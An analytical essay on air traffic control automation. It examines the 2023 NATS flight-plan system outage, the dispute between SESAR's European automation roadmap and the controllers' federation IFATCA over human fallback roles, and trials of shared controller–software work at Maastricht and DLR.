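NATS calculated that entering flight plans by hand at 80% of the automatic capacity through the busiest seven months of the year would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The CAA panel accepted that this was not justified on safety or cost grounds. The cost argument is the weaker one, because the panel put the total cost of the failure at £75–100 million, and the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every seven to nine years. But they would make more errors than the software, would help with only one kind of failure, and might wait years for it to happen.

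### Four hours to find the fault

The outage lasted almost six hours. NATS did not call the supplier until 12:39, more than four hours after the failure, and by 12:58 the supplier had told staff how to isolate the flight plan. Restarting and testing took most of the remaining time, with some delay from a password problem, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

The engineers had ruled out a single bad plan, which was the correct explanation, because they had paused the flow of new messages and thought that nothing was reaching FPRSA-R. But the message switch that supplies FPRSA-R keeps each plan in a queue until FPRSA-R confirms receipt. FPRSA-R never confirmed the bad plan, so the switch sent it again after every restart and FPRSA-R stopped again. Meanwhile, the engineers looked for a more complicated cause. The supplier had built both systems and knew how they worked together.

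The holiday roster contributed to the delay. NATS scheduled its engineers around planned maintenance rather than traffic, so the specialist qualified to carry out a full restart was on call at home. NATS decided at 10:12 to bring the specialist in, and the specialist arrived by car at 11:47. The more senior design expert, who later called the supplier, was contacted only after that. NATS estimated that without the drive it might have had a solution by about 11:23, still too late to change its 10:45 decision to restrict traffic.

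Most of the five questions have poor answers for these engineers. They did not know that the switch was resending the plan, and they had no ready diagram of how the systems connected. They were free to decide what to try, but they had discarded the right explanation. They also had less time than some of them thought. One checklist gave the expected outage as up to an hour, and teams disagreed about how long the stored data would protect them. The system was so reliable that they had little experience of unusual failures, and not all of them received the incident training that controllers did. Bainbridge's last irony, about the training that reliable systems require, applies to the people who repair automation as well as those who operate it.

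The problem may get worse as NATS's flight-data systems age. NATS originally planned to replace them in the 2000s and now expects to do so in 2030. By then, according to the CAA panel, the staff who understand them will have retired.

### Safety and service

The day was safe because controllers separated aircraft as they always do, with working radar and radios, while flow managers cut traffic to a level that the flight data could support. Controllers did not take over from a machine that morning. UK airspace handled 5,592 flights instead of the 7,536 that NATS had forecast, and flow managers found room for 365 flights beyond the official limits.

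In a preliminary report a week later, NATS (2023) estimated that airlines had cancelled more than 1,500 flights that Monday, and counted about 575 delayed flights. The CAA later estimated that about 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, another 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers did not get home until the following weekend.

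The fifth question, about responsibility and control, applies here to companies. Airlines had no control over NATS's software but bore about £65 million of the cost, while NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million. NATS opposed liability for the full losses, partly because it might discourage staff from restricting traffic when safety required it. The panel disagreed because safety was firmly established in NATS's culture and licence, and it recommended stronger penalties, though not unlimited liability. NATS's concern still deserves some weight, because the fallback was safe only if staff were willing to cut traffic early.

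### If the failed system had been separating aircraft

FPRSA-R could stop safely because no aircraft depended on it from minute to minute. If software that keeps aircraft apart failed, there would be no four-hour store of flight plans to fall back on, and restricting departures would not affect flights already in the air.

Suppose such a system handles 30 aircraft in a sector where a controller could manage 15, and each aircraft takes 20 minutes to cross. Suppose also that neighbouring sectors stop sending traffic the moment the system fails. If n is the number of aircraft, c the number a controller can manage and T the crossing time, the sector stays overloaded for

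T · (1 − c/n)

which is ten minutes here. The conflict in the first section took only eight minutes from start to finish. At first the controller would also have 435 pairs of aircraft to check for conflicts, rather than the 105 pairs among 15 aircraft.

These assumptions are optimistic. If the neighbouring sectors use the same software, the same fault could stop them too and leave them unable to hold traffic back. The calculation also assumes that the controller already knows the traffic, but someone who has only been watching may not. A separation system therefore needs to be able to fail partially, passing a single difficult conflict to a person while it keeps handling the rest.

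### What a fallback has to specify

The CAA panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review its contingency arrangements so that traffic could flow without restrictions for as long as possible. It also asked NATS to re-examine how it tests software and where its backups need different code, and to match engineering cover to traffic. Keeping a specialist on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5–16.9 million a year, so the panel suggested providing this cover mainly in summer. The panel also wanted the whole industry to rehearse major failures regularly.

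The panel also recommended that the CAA consider how much traffic a fallback could handle when it chooses which changes to audit. The regulator did not normally do this. It had not audited the 2021 rewrite because it judged, correctly, that the change was unlikely to introduce significant safety risks.

NATS filtered out similar flight plans almost immediately and installed a permanent software fix in September 2023. By the time it completed its main report, it had also corrected the login procedure and updated its manual on the two systems. Its work on staffing, emergency exercises and when to call for help still consisted mostly of reviews and plans. These plans need following up because an inquiry into NATS's December 2014 failure had already criticised the lack of preparation for major incidents, and NATS's investigators found it hard to tell whether the company had acted on past recommendations.

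A designer who names people as the fallback should therefore specify how much traffic they can handle, how many will be on duty and with what qualifications, how quickly traffic has to fall to that level, and how often they will practise. NATS knew how fast its staff could type in flight plans, but its checklist was written for a short outage and its roster was not based on traffic levels. A fair test would be to simulate the busiest hour of the year, switch the system off without warning, and let only the people on that day's roster respond.

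## Europe's 2045 automation plan and the controllers' counter-proposal

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), Europe's long-term plan for air traffic control, makes people the fallback for software that separates aircraft. It guides investment and research across the continent, and the partnership that runs SESAR has issued several editions since 2012. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, takes part in SESAR's research projects but has published a rival account of how people and machines should share the work. Much of the dispute is about how quickly a person can take over traffic that a machine has been handling, which can be measured.

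### Four roles and three dates

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, an appendix to the plan, gives the person a different role at each of four levels.

| Level and role | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enhanced decision-maker | Shows the feasible options | Makes every decision |
| 2. Director | Does the calculations and offers the best solution it finds | Evaluates the solution, improves it where necessary and has the final say |
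| 3. Supervisor | Handles the aircraft or tasks that the person assigns to it | Divides the work, oversees the machine and can override it |
| 4. Safeguarder | Runs by itself and suggests a lower level when it nears its limits | Supervises |

At levels 1 and 2 the controller still decides on every clearance. At level 3 the controller chooses which aircraft the machine will guide, handles the others, and can overrule the machine when they have information it lacks. (ARGOS, a Maastricht project described in the next section, divides traffic similarly.) At level 4 the controller has no aircraft of their own. SESAR matches its levels to EASA's scale for AI, which a later section covers.

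SESAR expects Europe to be at level 0 in 2030. This level, which comes before the four roles, is roughly how controllers work now, with some machine learning added. By 2035 Europe should reach level 2, with the help of speech recognition, displays that guide the controller's attention, and better predictions of flight paths. By 2045 it should reach level 4 for certain phases of flight, dropping to lower levels whenever the traffic falls outside a "predefined scope". By then, messages between computers will have replaced radio for most routine tasks. The milestones skip level 3, which is odd because a level 4 system would fall back to level 3 when it ran into difficulty, and working at level 3 would teach controllers how far they can trust the automation.

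The roadmap commits SESAR to involving the workforce in design from the early stages, having end users test each system on its own and with other systems, and monitoring measures of human performance. It also promises AI that operators can interpret, duties that match human abilities and limits, and training that preserves the skills controllers need. Most of these commitments describe a good design process. The promises about duties and skills also cover the finished job, but the roadmap sets no figures for them, such as a minimum warning time or a number of hours of manual work.

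SESAR also expects some jobs to change radically as people become "system components" (SESAR's inverted commas) that share responsibility for safety with the automation. A component can be replaced once something else does its job better, and SESAR intends to develop automation until it handles situations at least as well as it would with a person involved.

The plan is unclear about what a safeguarder would do all day. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Key transformation levers*, another part of the plan, the system will handle both normal and abnormal situations in the fully automated phases, but people will be free to act flexibly, especially in abnormal ones. Under the definition of the safeguarder, the person supervises throughout, but in the roadmap's introduction, the automation requests supervision when a situation becomes too complex for it. Continuous supervision and supervision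 on request require different rosters and training.

Baumgartner finds in *The future of Air Traffic Management* that the controller's role has remained ambiguous from the first edition of the plan to the latest. In some versions the controller disappears, in others they manage the system, and in others they are an essential member of a human-machine team. Baumgartner coordinates IFATCA's work with SESAR, so this is a partisan reading, but the 2025 text supports it.

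### How long the safeguarder has

Suppose a line of storms moves into a sector running at level 4. Pilots start asking for routes around it, and the system reports that it is nearing its limits and suggests a return to level 3. At that moment two aircraft are flying head-on at the same height, each at 480 knots and 80 nautical miles apart. They are closing at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute. If nobody acts, they will be less than 5 miles apart after

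t = (80 − 5) / 16 ≈ 4.7 minutes

Controllers usually resolve the conflict by moving one of the two aircraft up or down 1,000 feet. This takes a minute at a rate of 1,000 feet a minute, and the instruction, the readback and the pilot's response take perhaps another half minute. The controller therefore has about 3.2 minutes to notice the suggestion, understand the traffic, find this pair and choose a solution. At Level 3, the controller must also decide which aircraft the machine should keep.

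The same arithmetic gives the distance at which the system would have to hand over:

D = m + V · (R + E)

where m is the minimum separation, V the closing speed in miles a minute, R the time the controller needs to rebuild the picture and decide, and E the minute and a half it takes to carry out the decision. If R is 45 seconds, the system can wait until the aircraft are 41 miles apart. If R is five minutes it must hand over at 109 miles, and if R is ten minutes, at 189. At that range the two aircraft may well be in different sectors, and the storm that will defeat the software may not have formed.

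The nearest measurement of R is encouraging for SESAR. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues describe a NASA simulation with eight retired American controllers and up to 22 aircraft in the sector. In one condition, the radar screen stayed blank until software detected a conflict, then showed all the traffic with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted. In hour-long runs, the controllers gave their first clearance about 45 seconds after the software detected the conflict. When they watched the traffic throughout and found the conflicts themselves, they gave it about 68 seconds after marking one.

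The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the result was reversed in an earlier analysis that included 20-minute runs. In that analysis, controllers solved 49% of conflicts within 30 seconds with the blank screen and 59% with the normal one. Controllers who had been looking at a blank screen could still usually resolve a conflict in about a minute.

Some of them may have chosen cruder solutions, though, such as changes of altitude, because the screen went blank again once the conflict was gone. They also had an easier task than the safeguarder, because the software was working properly and showed them which two aircraft to deal with. A safeguarder takes over the whole sector from software that has just reported trouble, so the software's list of conflicts may be unreliable.

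Shift changes are closer to that situation, because the incoming controller takes over everything. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) reports that American controllers made more of their separation errors in the first ten minutes at a position than in any later ten-minute period, a pattern that had lasted for decades. An earlier analysis put 15–18% of errors in each of the first three ten-minute periods. This is weak evidence of how long the picture takes to build, because many sessions end before the seventieth minute, leaving fewer controllers to make errors in the later periods. The earlier analysis had no data on how many controllers were still working in each period.

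Bailey and colleagues give a more useful account of a good handover, based on work by EUROCONTROL researchers. The incoming controller recalls how the sector normally looks, scans the radar, watches the outgoing controller work and listens to a briefing. The incoming controller uses this to work out the outgoing controller's plan, projects it forward to look for conflicts, and then turns it into their own plan. A controller who skips the outgoing controller's plan can miss actions it requires, such as turning an aircraft within the next ten minutes. EUROCONTROL's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2004) advises the outgoing controller to stay available for a few minutes afterwards.

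SESAR's plan would make several of these steps harder. Controllers would qualify on the system rather than on particular sectors, and the airspace would change shape in near real time, so a safeguarder might not remember what the sector normally looks like. They would also have to work out a computer's plan instead of a colleague's. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a Swedish design proposal for such handovers, warns in its introduction that taking over may take longer than handling the situation without automation from the start.

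A designer could give the person more time by making the machine hand over gradually, or by having it issue only clearances that keep aircraft apart without further instructions, as NATS teaches its trainees to do. In the storm example, the machine would then have put the two aircraft on different levels long before it handed over. But the safeguarder's definition does not require this, sets no minimum notice, and does not cover what happens if the person declines the suggestion or fails to see it.

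### Experiments on watching

All this assumes that the system detects its own limits. If it fails without warning, the person has to discover the problem, a task researchers have studied for longer. Many of the early experiments responded to *free flight*, an American proposal of the 1990s under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart while controllers monitored.

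The best-known experiment is in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001). Each certified controller handled simulated traffic in two ways. In active control, they detected conflicts and resolved them with clearances. As monitors, they only clicked a button when they saw a conflict coming. Traffic averaged 11 aircraft in the moderate scenarios and 17 in the dense ones. The experimenters rotated the sector and changed the call signs so they could reuse the same conflicts.

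Controllers missed significantly more conflicts in dense traffic (about 65%) than in moderate traffic (about 15%), but monitoring did not significantly change how many they missed. It did make them report conflicts later, on average 197 seconds ahead, compared with 251 seconds when they were in control. Monitoring caused no delay in moderate traffic but a delay of 118 seconds in dense traffic. In the head-on example, that delay would use up two-fifths of the time before the aircraft lose separation. Monitoring also did not measurably reduce the controllers' workload.

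A 65% miss rate suggests that the dense scenarios were close to unworkable in either role, and the controllers were unused to airspace without fixed routes. They were also monitoring pilots, whose intentions they could not see, whereas good software could display its plans. The exact figures may therefore not apply to a safeguarder. The pattern is still awkward for SESAR, because dense traffic is the reason for automating.

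Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*, had already found that controllers understood the traffic less well when monitoring it, and that the loss grew as the task load rose. The controllers noticed no change in their understanding and found monitoring less work. A safeguarder might therefore feel well informed when they are not, and a trial that relies on participants' own ratings of their understanding would not detect this.

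Even a monitor who spots trouble has to decide whether to act. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trained controllers, pilots and dispatchers in the rules of a future system and took them through situations that might arise in it. A controller who steps in early has little evidence of a problem and disrupts traffic that might not have needed help, but waiting for better evidence leaves less time to act on it. Better displays can ease this dilemma but can't remove it, because the evidence grows along with the danger.

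Later experiments replaced the pilots with software. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simplified control task with 30 conflicts. For half of the students, the software resolved conflicts itself. For the others, it highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the rest to them. Both versions missed the same six conflicts, and the students with the more capable software took longer to resolve them. This fits a wider pattern that the paper calls the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Griffiths and colleagues note that some studies have found exceptions.

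The participants were students rather than controllers, and no regulator would approve software that misses one conflict in five. A real system would fail far less often, but this would probably make the person monitoring it even slower, because the students had learned to expect failures.

Researchers have tried to keep people alert while they monitor automation. *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) reports a test in which eight people supervised a fully automated system that asked them yes-or-no questions about the traffic at regular intervals. The more demanding questions reduced the peak in workload after a failure, but safety and efficiency did not clearly improve. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a more intrusive method, tested on 14 people, in which the system measured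 brain activity and eye movements and adjusted its level of automation to the controller's vigilance. Lowering the automation gives the controller real work instead of artificial questions, which is closer to IFATCA's aim of giving controllers real work all the time.

### IFATCA's alternative

IFATCA bases its case on the *joint cognitive system*, a concept developed by the researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. In this concept, people, procedures and machines form one unit that keeps control of the traffic. An engineer using it tests whether the whole unit copes with surprises, rather than scoring the software and the controller separately.

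IFATCA gives the example of a pilot who asks to fly around a storm. The detour makes that flight safer, but it complicates the traffic and leaves the controller less room to manoeuvre other aircraft. Controllers often accept this difficulty deliberately, and on bad days they skip some coordination procedures to cope with it. A safety assessment of one tool or one aircraft would miss this trade-off, and software that does not account for it could disrupt it.

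The federation therefore rejects scales of automation. In its 2024 guidance, it criticises an earlier SESAR scale whose top level removes the operator, arguing that designers would have to foresee every situation before anyone could safely reach that level. IFATCA would even replace the word "automation" with "technology", because a machine can work independently only where somebody controls everything that reaches it, and nobody has that control in aviation.

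The point about foresight is strong, but dropping the levels of automation would not help, because a regulator still has to write down which instructions a machine may issue by itself. SESAR's newer scale at least describes each level by what the person does, and the roadmap uses some of the federation's vocabulary, such as "system components" that belong to "joint and distributed cognitive systems".

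IFATCA uses the term *left-over design* for the practice, criticised by Bainbridge, of giving people whatever engineers cannot automate. The federation's guidance adds that strategic planning and moral problems, as well as emergencies, are hard to turn into algorithms, and that a controller who has been passive all day is badly placed to take on any of them. SESAR's Alain Siebert describes nearly the same division of work as a benefit. In *Interview with... Alain Siebert* (2025), published by the Italian air traffic control company ENAV, he looks forward to machines doing what can be automated while professionals concentrate on challenges that need "uniquely human judgment".

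IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) proposes replacing left-over design with one that keeps controllers inside the "core control loops". They would still set goals, interpret the traffic, plan, act and check the result. Software would supply information, recommendations and explanations, but controllers and their supervisors would make the final decisions. In the head-on example, a tool might detect the two aircraft when they are 200 miles apart, propose a change of level and show which other flights the change would affect. The controller would decide what to do, and would already know the traffic if the tool failed.

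This looks much like SESAR's levels 1 and 2, so the two sides largely agree about the period up to 2035. They may still disagree about level 2, because the federation expects controllers' skills to fade wherever software takes over interpreting traffic, even if a person approves the result. Their main disagreement is about the decade after 2035.

IFATCA also wants developers to plan for partial failure from the start, by giving controllers clearly marked modes, fallback procedures, regular training with parts of the system missing, and displays that help them take tasks back quickly. The Zurich controller in 2002 had no such training, and his screen did not show that the conflict alert was off. The federation accepts extra workload from a new tool only if safety improves. It would measure the improvement by how well controllers predict, monitor and respond to disturbances, not by traffic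 handled or delay avoided.

SESAR expects humans and automation to share responsibility, whereas IFATCA insists that only people can hold it and wants it shared between controllers, designers, managers and politicians. The 2026 report adds that controllers cannot fairly be held fully responsible for the errors of opaque software that they had no influence over, and that each party's share should reflect its actual control and knowledge.

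IFATCA has the stronger argument. A computer can't lose its licence or stand trial, so any share of responsibility that SESAR assigns to the automation will fall on a person, and the roadmap does not identify that person. IFATCA's principle also needs more detail. Even if everyone is responsible, a court may still start with the controller, whose voice is on the recording. Baumgartner describes liability as perhaps the biggest issue that people avoid discussing.

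The federation is less consistent about control. According to its guidance, the human operator always stays in control, but in the six-point statement in its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2025), IFATCA only asks everyone involved in a design to discuss whether the AI or the controller is in charge. The 2026 report also suggests that researchers may expect too much of AI in separating aircraft, and that AI is more promising for forecasting and for processing speech and images. IFATCA offers no test results for this view, which is the part of its case most likely to become outdated because software changes faster than human attention does.

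Like the controllers' counter-proposal, CANSO's *Monitoring* (2022) questions whether pushing people into a monitoring role is the right approach, even though CANSO represents air traffic control companies, which would save money if each controller could handle more flights.

### The planners' reply

SESAR's first argument for automation is traffic growth. European controllers handled nearly 11 million flights in 2019, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects about 16 million by 2050, along with drones, air taxis and high-altitude aircraft. Hydrogen and electric airliners may carry fewer passengers each, so airlines would need more flights to move the same number of people. The war in Ukraine has also closed about a fifth of Europe's civil airspace. As the first section explained, splitting sectors eventually stops helping, so anyone who wants controllers involved in every decision has to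 explain how they will handle nearly 50% more flights.

Traffic growth is a good argument for the tools of levels 1 and 2, which IFATCA could mostly accept, but a weaker one for level 4, because most of the growth would come long before the safeguarder role is introduced. The plan also cites forecasts of about 5% growth a year until 2030. From 11 million flights in 2024, that would bring traffic to about 14.7 million by 2030, three-quarters of the way to the 2050 figure. Europe is still supposed to be at level 0 in 2030.

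Staffing is the second argument for the plan. *Europe unveils new plan to modernise critical infrastructure for aviation*, a SESAR announcement carried by Commercial UAV News, lists staff shortages and fluctuating traffic among the pressures on the system. If controllers were qualified on the system rather than on one sector, managers could move them to wherever the traffic was. That would be a gain, and cutting the number of flights during a storm or a strike has drawbacks too. But a safeguarder who must be able to run the sector manually still needs most of a controller's training, so the savings depend on how much the plan relies on that person.

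Thales' *European ATM Master Plan* adds human error to the case for automation. The company, which sells air traffic systems, argues that controllers alone will not be able to manage the coming complexity and that AI tools reduce their mistakes. The Überlingen collision shows what can happen when one overloaded controller works with a degraded system. SafeTeam Consortium's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023), from an EU-funded project, makes a more careful case. It argues that controllers need highly reliable automation of simple traffic to concentrate on difficult traffic, and accepts that their skills may suffer. DataBeacon, the company responsible for the document, also has a commercial interest, because it developed the digital assistant that the document analyses.

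IFATCA objects that nobody can foresee everything. The planners' best answer is the predefined scope, which limits what has to be foreseen. Engineers could restrict level 4 to, say, aircraft cruising in good weather with working data links, test it thoroughly there, and leave everything else to people. The remaining problem is that the system has to recognise when it is about to leave its scope, early enough for the value of R that controllers really need. This is easier when the change is predictable, such as a forecast storm or the end of the cruise. There is almost no warning of a sudden loss of cabin pressure, which sends an aircraft down through several occupied levels within a minute or two.

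### What evidence would decide it

On safety alone, the comparison is fairly simple to write down. Let h be today's rate of serious separation failures per flight hour. At level 4, let a be the rate at which the system hands over traffic that needs urgent action, and p the chance that the person does not recover in time. Let s be the rate of dangerous errors that the system does not report, and q the chance that nobody catches them. Level 4 is safer if

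a · p + s · q < h

SESAR's case depends on a and s being very small, and IFATCA's on p and q being large. Both could be right. If s is a tenth of h and urgent handovers are rare enough, level 4 is safer than today's system even if the safeguarder never catches a silent error. But then the safeguarder contributes almost nothing, and SESAR would struggle to call the system human-centric. If safety does depend on the safeguarder, someone has to show that p and q are low.

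The experiments so far have been too short to show whether controllers lose skills. Willems and Truitt's scenarios lasted 30 minutes, and in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, the level of automation, on SESAR's own scale, changed every eight minutes. In 1998 the National Research Council recommended modelling recovery from failures in dense traffic and having a simulator for studying how people respond to rare, unexpected events. Some of this work may now happen, because a 2025 call for SESAR research, listed in FASI's *Next generation ATS platforms for en-route and TMA operations*, includes separation management at high levels of automation and future human-machine teaming.

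A convincing trial would use working controllers who had spent a year or more mostly supervising the automation, at the traffic levels planned for 2045. The experimenters would introduce failures without warning, including some that the system doesn't report, and record how long each controller takes to give a correct clearance and how close the aircraft come to each other. The slowest controllers matter more than the average, because the system has to give enough notice for whoever is on duty. If nearly all the controllers recovered with time to spare, IFATCA's main objection would fail.

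IFATCA's design also needs a trial. It does better than level 4 on three of the five questions (information, choice and skill), but it could fail on time, because dense traffic may leave a controller too few minutes to take part in every decision. The federation should have to show that a controller with good tools can handle the extra flights without rushing the approvals.

No controller has yet spent a year supervising automation, and a simulator can't easily provide that experience. Working at level 3 could, because controllers would hand over some aircraft to the automation and keep others. Researchers could then track the controllers' skills from year to year. If SESAR set a separate date for level 3, perhaps 2040, it could make the move to level 4 depend on the researchers' findings.

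## Maastricht and Braunschweig: dividing the work between controller and machine

SESAR's milestones skip the stage at which controllers and software each handle part of the traffic, but two European teams are working on it. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC) controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. It wants software to take the easy flights and leave the difficult ones to controllers. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) in Braunschweig began with the two-person team and asked whether one controller with a digital partner could do the work of both. DLR used one of MUAC's German sectors for a simulation.

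### How ARGOS chooses a clearance

Maastricht's system is called ARGOS, short for ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx lists its rules. A clearance must keep the aircraft inside the sector and away from all other traffic. Within those limits, the software tries to send the flight straight to its sector exit point, climb it to its exit level as early as possible, or bring it down as late as possible. Its solutions must also be stable, so that it doesn't propose one turn now and a different one ten seconds later.

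The required gap between aircraft grows with the length of the forecast, because small errors in predicted speed and direction add up. It is 5 nautical miles for the present moment, 6 for one minute ahead and 8 for eight minutes ahead. In the crossing example from the first section, aiming for 8 miles instead of 5 raises the turn from about 7 degrees to about 11.

Suppose the forecast shows two aircraft passing 7 miles apart in eight minutes. A controller could leave them alone and check again later. ARGOS has to treat them as a conflict, although a forecast of 7 miles would be enough a few minutes later. This margin is sensible for a machine that acts by itself, but it uses up airspace, and some of the resulting clearances will look unnecessary to a controller.

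Better forecasts would allow smaller margins, so MUAC trains models in advance to predict climb rates and speeds from the aircraft type, airline, airports and temperature. The software sends its clearances by data link and checks them against data that the aircraft transmits, such as the altitude the crew has selected. This check replaces the readback and improves on it in one respect, because it shows what the pilots entered rather than what they said.

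According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system will show controllers all conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry some out without a controller "under certain conditions (e.g. night traffic)". It is still in development, and in May EUROCONTROL (2026) was looking for a programmer to work on its displays.

### Two paths, one destination

Maastricht chose to automate a small, restricted part of its traffic completely and then enlarge that part, an approach Hendrickx calls Path B. On Path A, a control centre hands one function after another to the computer for every flight, until people are monitoring decisions they no longer make. Maastricht chose Path B to avoid this monitoring stage. Driverless taxis developed in a similar way, with full automation inside a few mapped districts.

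de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, give the reasoning behind this. (Tisza works at MUAC, the others at Delft University of Technology.) A controller who has to approve a computer's solution must analyse the traffic again to check it, which can take longer than solving the problem from scratch. They compare this to supervising a trainee. If controller and computer have separate flights, each can do the whole job for their own, and the controller keeps practising all of it.

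NASA had already tried dividing the work by task. In simulations in the late 2000s, Thomas Prevot and colleagues assigned routine conflicts across a whole sector to software and left the exceptions to controllers, with up to about three times the traffic of the time. No control centre has adopted the arrangement. The NASA group also asked controllers which tasks they would give up, and de Rooij and colleagues got similar answers when they put part of the same questionnaire to controllers in Maastricht. The Maastricht controllers were willing to share or hand over routine tasks and long-term planning, but wanted to keep short-term decisions.

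Both paths lead to full automation, which Hendrickx's slides describe as a system supervised by itself and "a few system engineers". Path B's supporters rarely discuss the tension between this outcome and MUAC's promise, in its strategy, to keep staff engaged in critical decisions. Path B is compatible with this promise only if the centre stops enlarging the automated part at some point, or if the complex flights never run out.

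### Which flights are basic

Under ARGOS, a *basic* flight is one that needs little attention, such as an airliner crossing the sector at a constant high level. A *complex* flight has to change level, perhaps several times, or may come close to several others. The first part of this definition is easy to program, because the flight plan shows the levels. The second part depends on the other traffic, so a flight can switch between the two groups more than once. For example, a basic flight can become complex when a storm forces its neighbour off course. Hendrickx lists sorting flights into the two groups as an advanced requirement, not an initial one.

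A later study by the Delft group found that controllers largely agree about which flights are easiest and hardest, but differ on those in between. That agreement is enough to start with, since Path B begins with the easiest flights.

Starting with night traffic has a drawback, because dividing the work by flight keeps a controller busy only while there are difficult flights to handle. Night traffic is light and simple, so the software is least likely to fail, but almost every flight may also count as basic. The controller would then have no aircraft of their own and would in effect be SESAR's safeguarder, at the hours when people find it hardest to stay alert.

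### Six controllers and an automated colleague

De Rooij and colleagues tested the idea with six MUAC controllers, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Each worked alone for 90 minutes in a simulation of two combined sectors, with an average of 21 aircraft present and a peak of 30. MUAC controllers normally handle 20 to 25 in an area of that size. For each arriving flight, the participants chose whether to take it themselves or delegate it, and they could change their minds at any time. Flights they controlled appeared in green and delegated ones in blue.

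The software separated the flights delegated to it from each other by changing their levels, but it could not turn an aircraft or shorten its route, and it gave no notice of what it was about to do. If a delegated flight conflicted with one the controller was handling, the controller had to resolve the conflict, because the software had no information about the controller's plans.

Before each flight arrived, its colour also suggested who should take it. Each controller had a different scheme, which the researchers did not explain.

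| Controller | Flights suggested for the software | Flight time delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 77% |
| 2 | Those changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 85% |
| 3 | Those entering through the eastern sector, Jever | 60% |
| 4 | Those entering through the busier sector, Delta | 88% |
| 5 | None | 80% |
| 6 | All | 77% |

Under the scheme, one controller was told to keep every flight and another to delegate every flight, but the first delegated slightly more than the second. Only controller 3 made much effort to follow the suggestions, after noticing that the software was controlling one of the sectors alone, and remarked that a single manual flight among automated ones was hard to handle. The others mostly judged each flight by the traffic around it. They kept aircraft that were climbing, descending or in conflict, and handed them over once the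 difficult part was finished. A fixed label of "basic" or "complex" would not allow for this.

Delegating flights to the software did not clearly reduce workload. The controllers rated their workload every three minutes, and the ratings showed no significant relation to the share of flights the software handled. Afterwards, though, most felt that automation had made their work lighter. Traffic was fairly light and there was no radio work, so there may have been little workload to remove. The controllers also issued 51% of all clearances while handling only 23% of the flight time. They would take a flight, give it the shortcut the software couldn't, and hand it back, often within a minute.

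Another reason to expect a modest effect is that much of a controller's work consists of comparing aircraft with each other. Among n flights there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the software handles a share s of the flights, it handles only about s² of the pairs, because the controller remains responsible for every mixed one. Of the 210 pairs among 21 aircraft, the controller still has 165 if the software takes 10 aircraft, and 90 if it takes 16. Most pairs never come near each other, and a good allocation would assign both aircraft in a troublesome pair to the controller or both to the software. Even so, a centre that automates its easiest third of flights should expect the workload to fall by less than a third.

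The most important result is a single incident in which a delegated flight and a manual one came close enough to set off a last-minute conflict alert. The alert surprised the controller, who had missed the delegated flight in "a sea of blue aircraft". All six controllers said they paid less attention to the blue, delegated flights, as if they had already transferred them to another sector, though they knew they were still responsible for them.

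One surprise in nine hours of simulated control is too little data to estimate a failure rate. The simulator also lacked a tool that searches for conflicts several minutes ahead, which a real control room would have. But the surprise happened because controllers were paying less attention to the blue flights, which is what makes delegation attractive. Controllers who do this may miss a mixed conflict, but watching the blue flights as closely as the green ones would save them no effort.

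De Rooij and colleagues would let the software solve mixed conflicts too. But the controller and the software might then both move their aircraft at once, and both correct the result. An allocation program could prevent this by assigning interacting flights to the same side beforehand, or by determining which of the two aircraft can move with less disruption. An easier first step would be to show controllers the software's planned actions. All six controllers wanted to see at least where an automated climb or descent would begin and end. Several took flights back shortly before an expected descent, just to avoid being surprised.

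After ten minutes of training, none of the six controllers had much trust in the software, but by the end most trusted it. However, they had only seen it work without mistakes, in a simulation with no wind, no emergencies and pilots who obeyed instantly.

### One controller instead of two

DLR addressed the staff shortage more directly. Europe lacks about 700 controllers, according to *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* by Böhm, Meier and colleagues. In some sectors, one controller already does both the executive's and the planner's job when traffic is light. DLR wants to make this *single-controller operation* a planned arrangement for busy periods too, with software to make up for the missing colleague.

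The first version used six separate tools. One highlighted conflicts expected within five minutes, aircraft entering the sector and failures of the data link. Another accepted requests from neighbouring sectors on the planner's behalf if they caused no conflict. A third suggested a new route when the controller asked for one. The other three showed when flights were due to leave, showed where traffic would become dense, and announced some events by sound.

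*Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of these tools with seven controllers from Germany and Austria in autumn 2023. The controllers worked in teams of two with conventional equipment, and alone with the tools. Traffic was at 40% or 80% of *declared capacity*, the most flights the sector may accept in a given period. Aircraft lost separation seven times in 11 team runs and never in 14 runs with a single controller.

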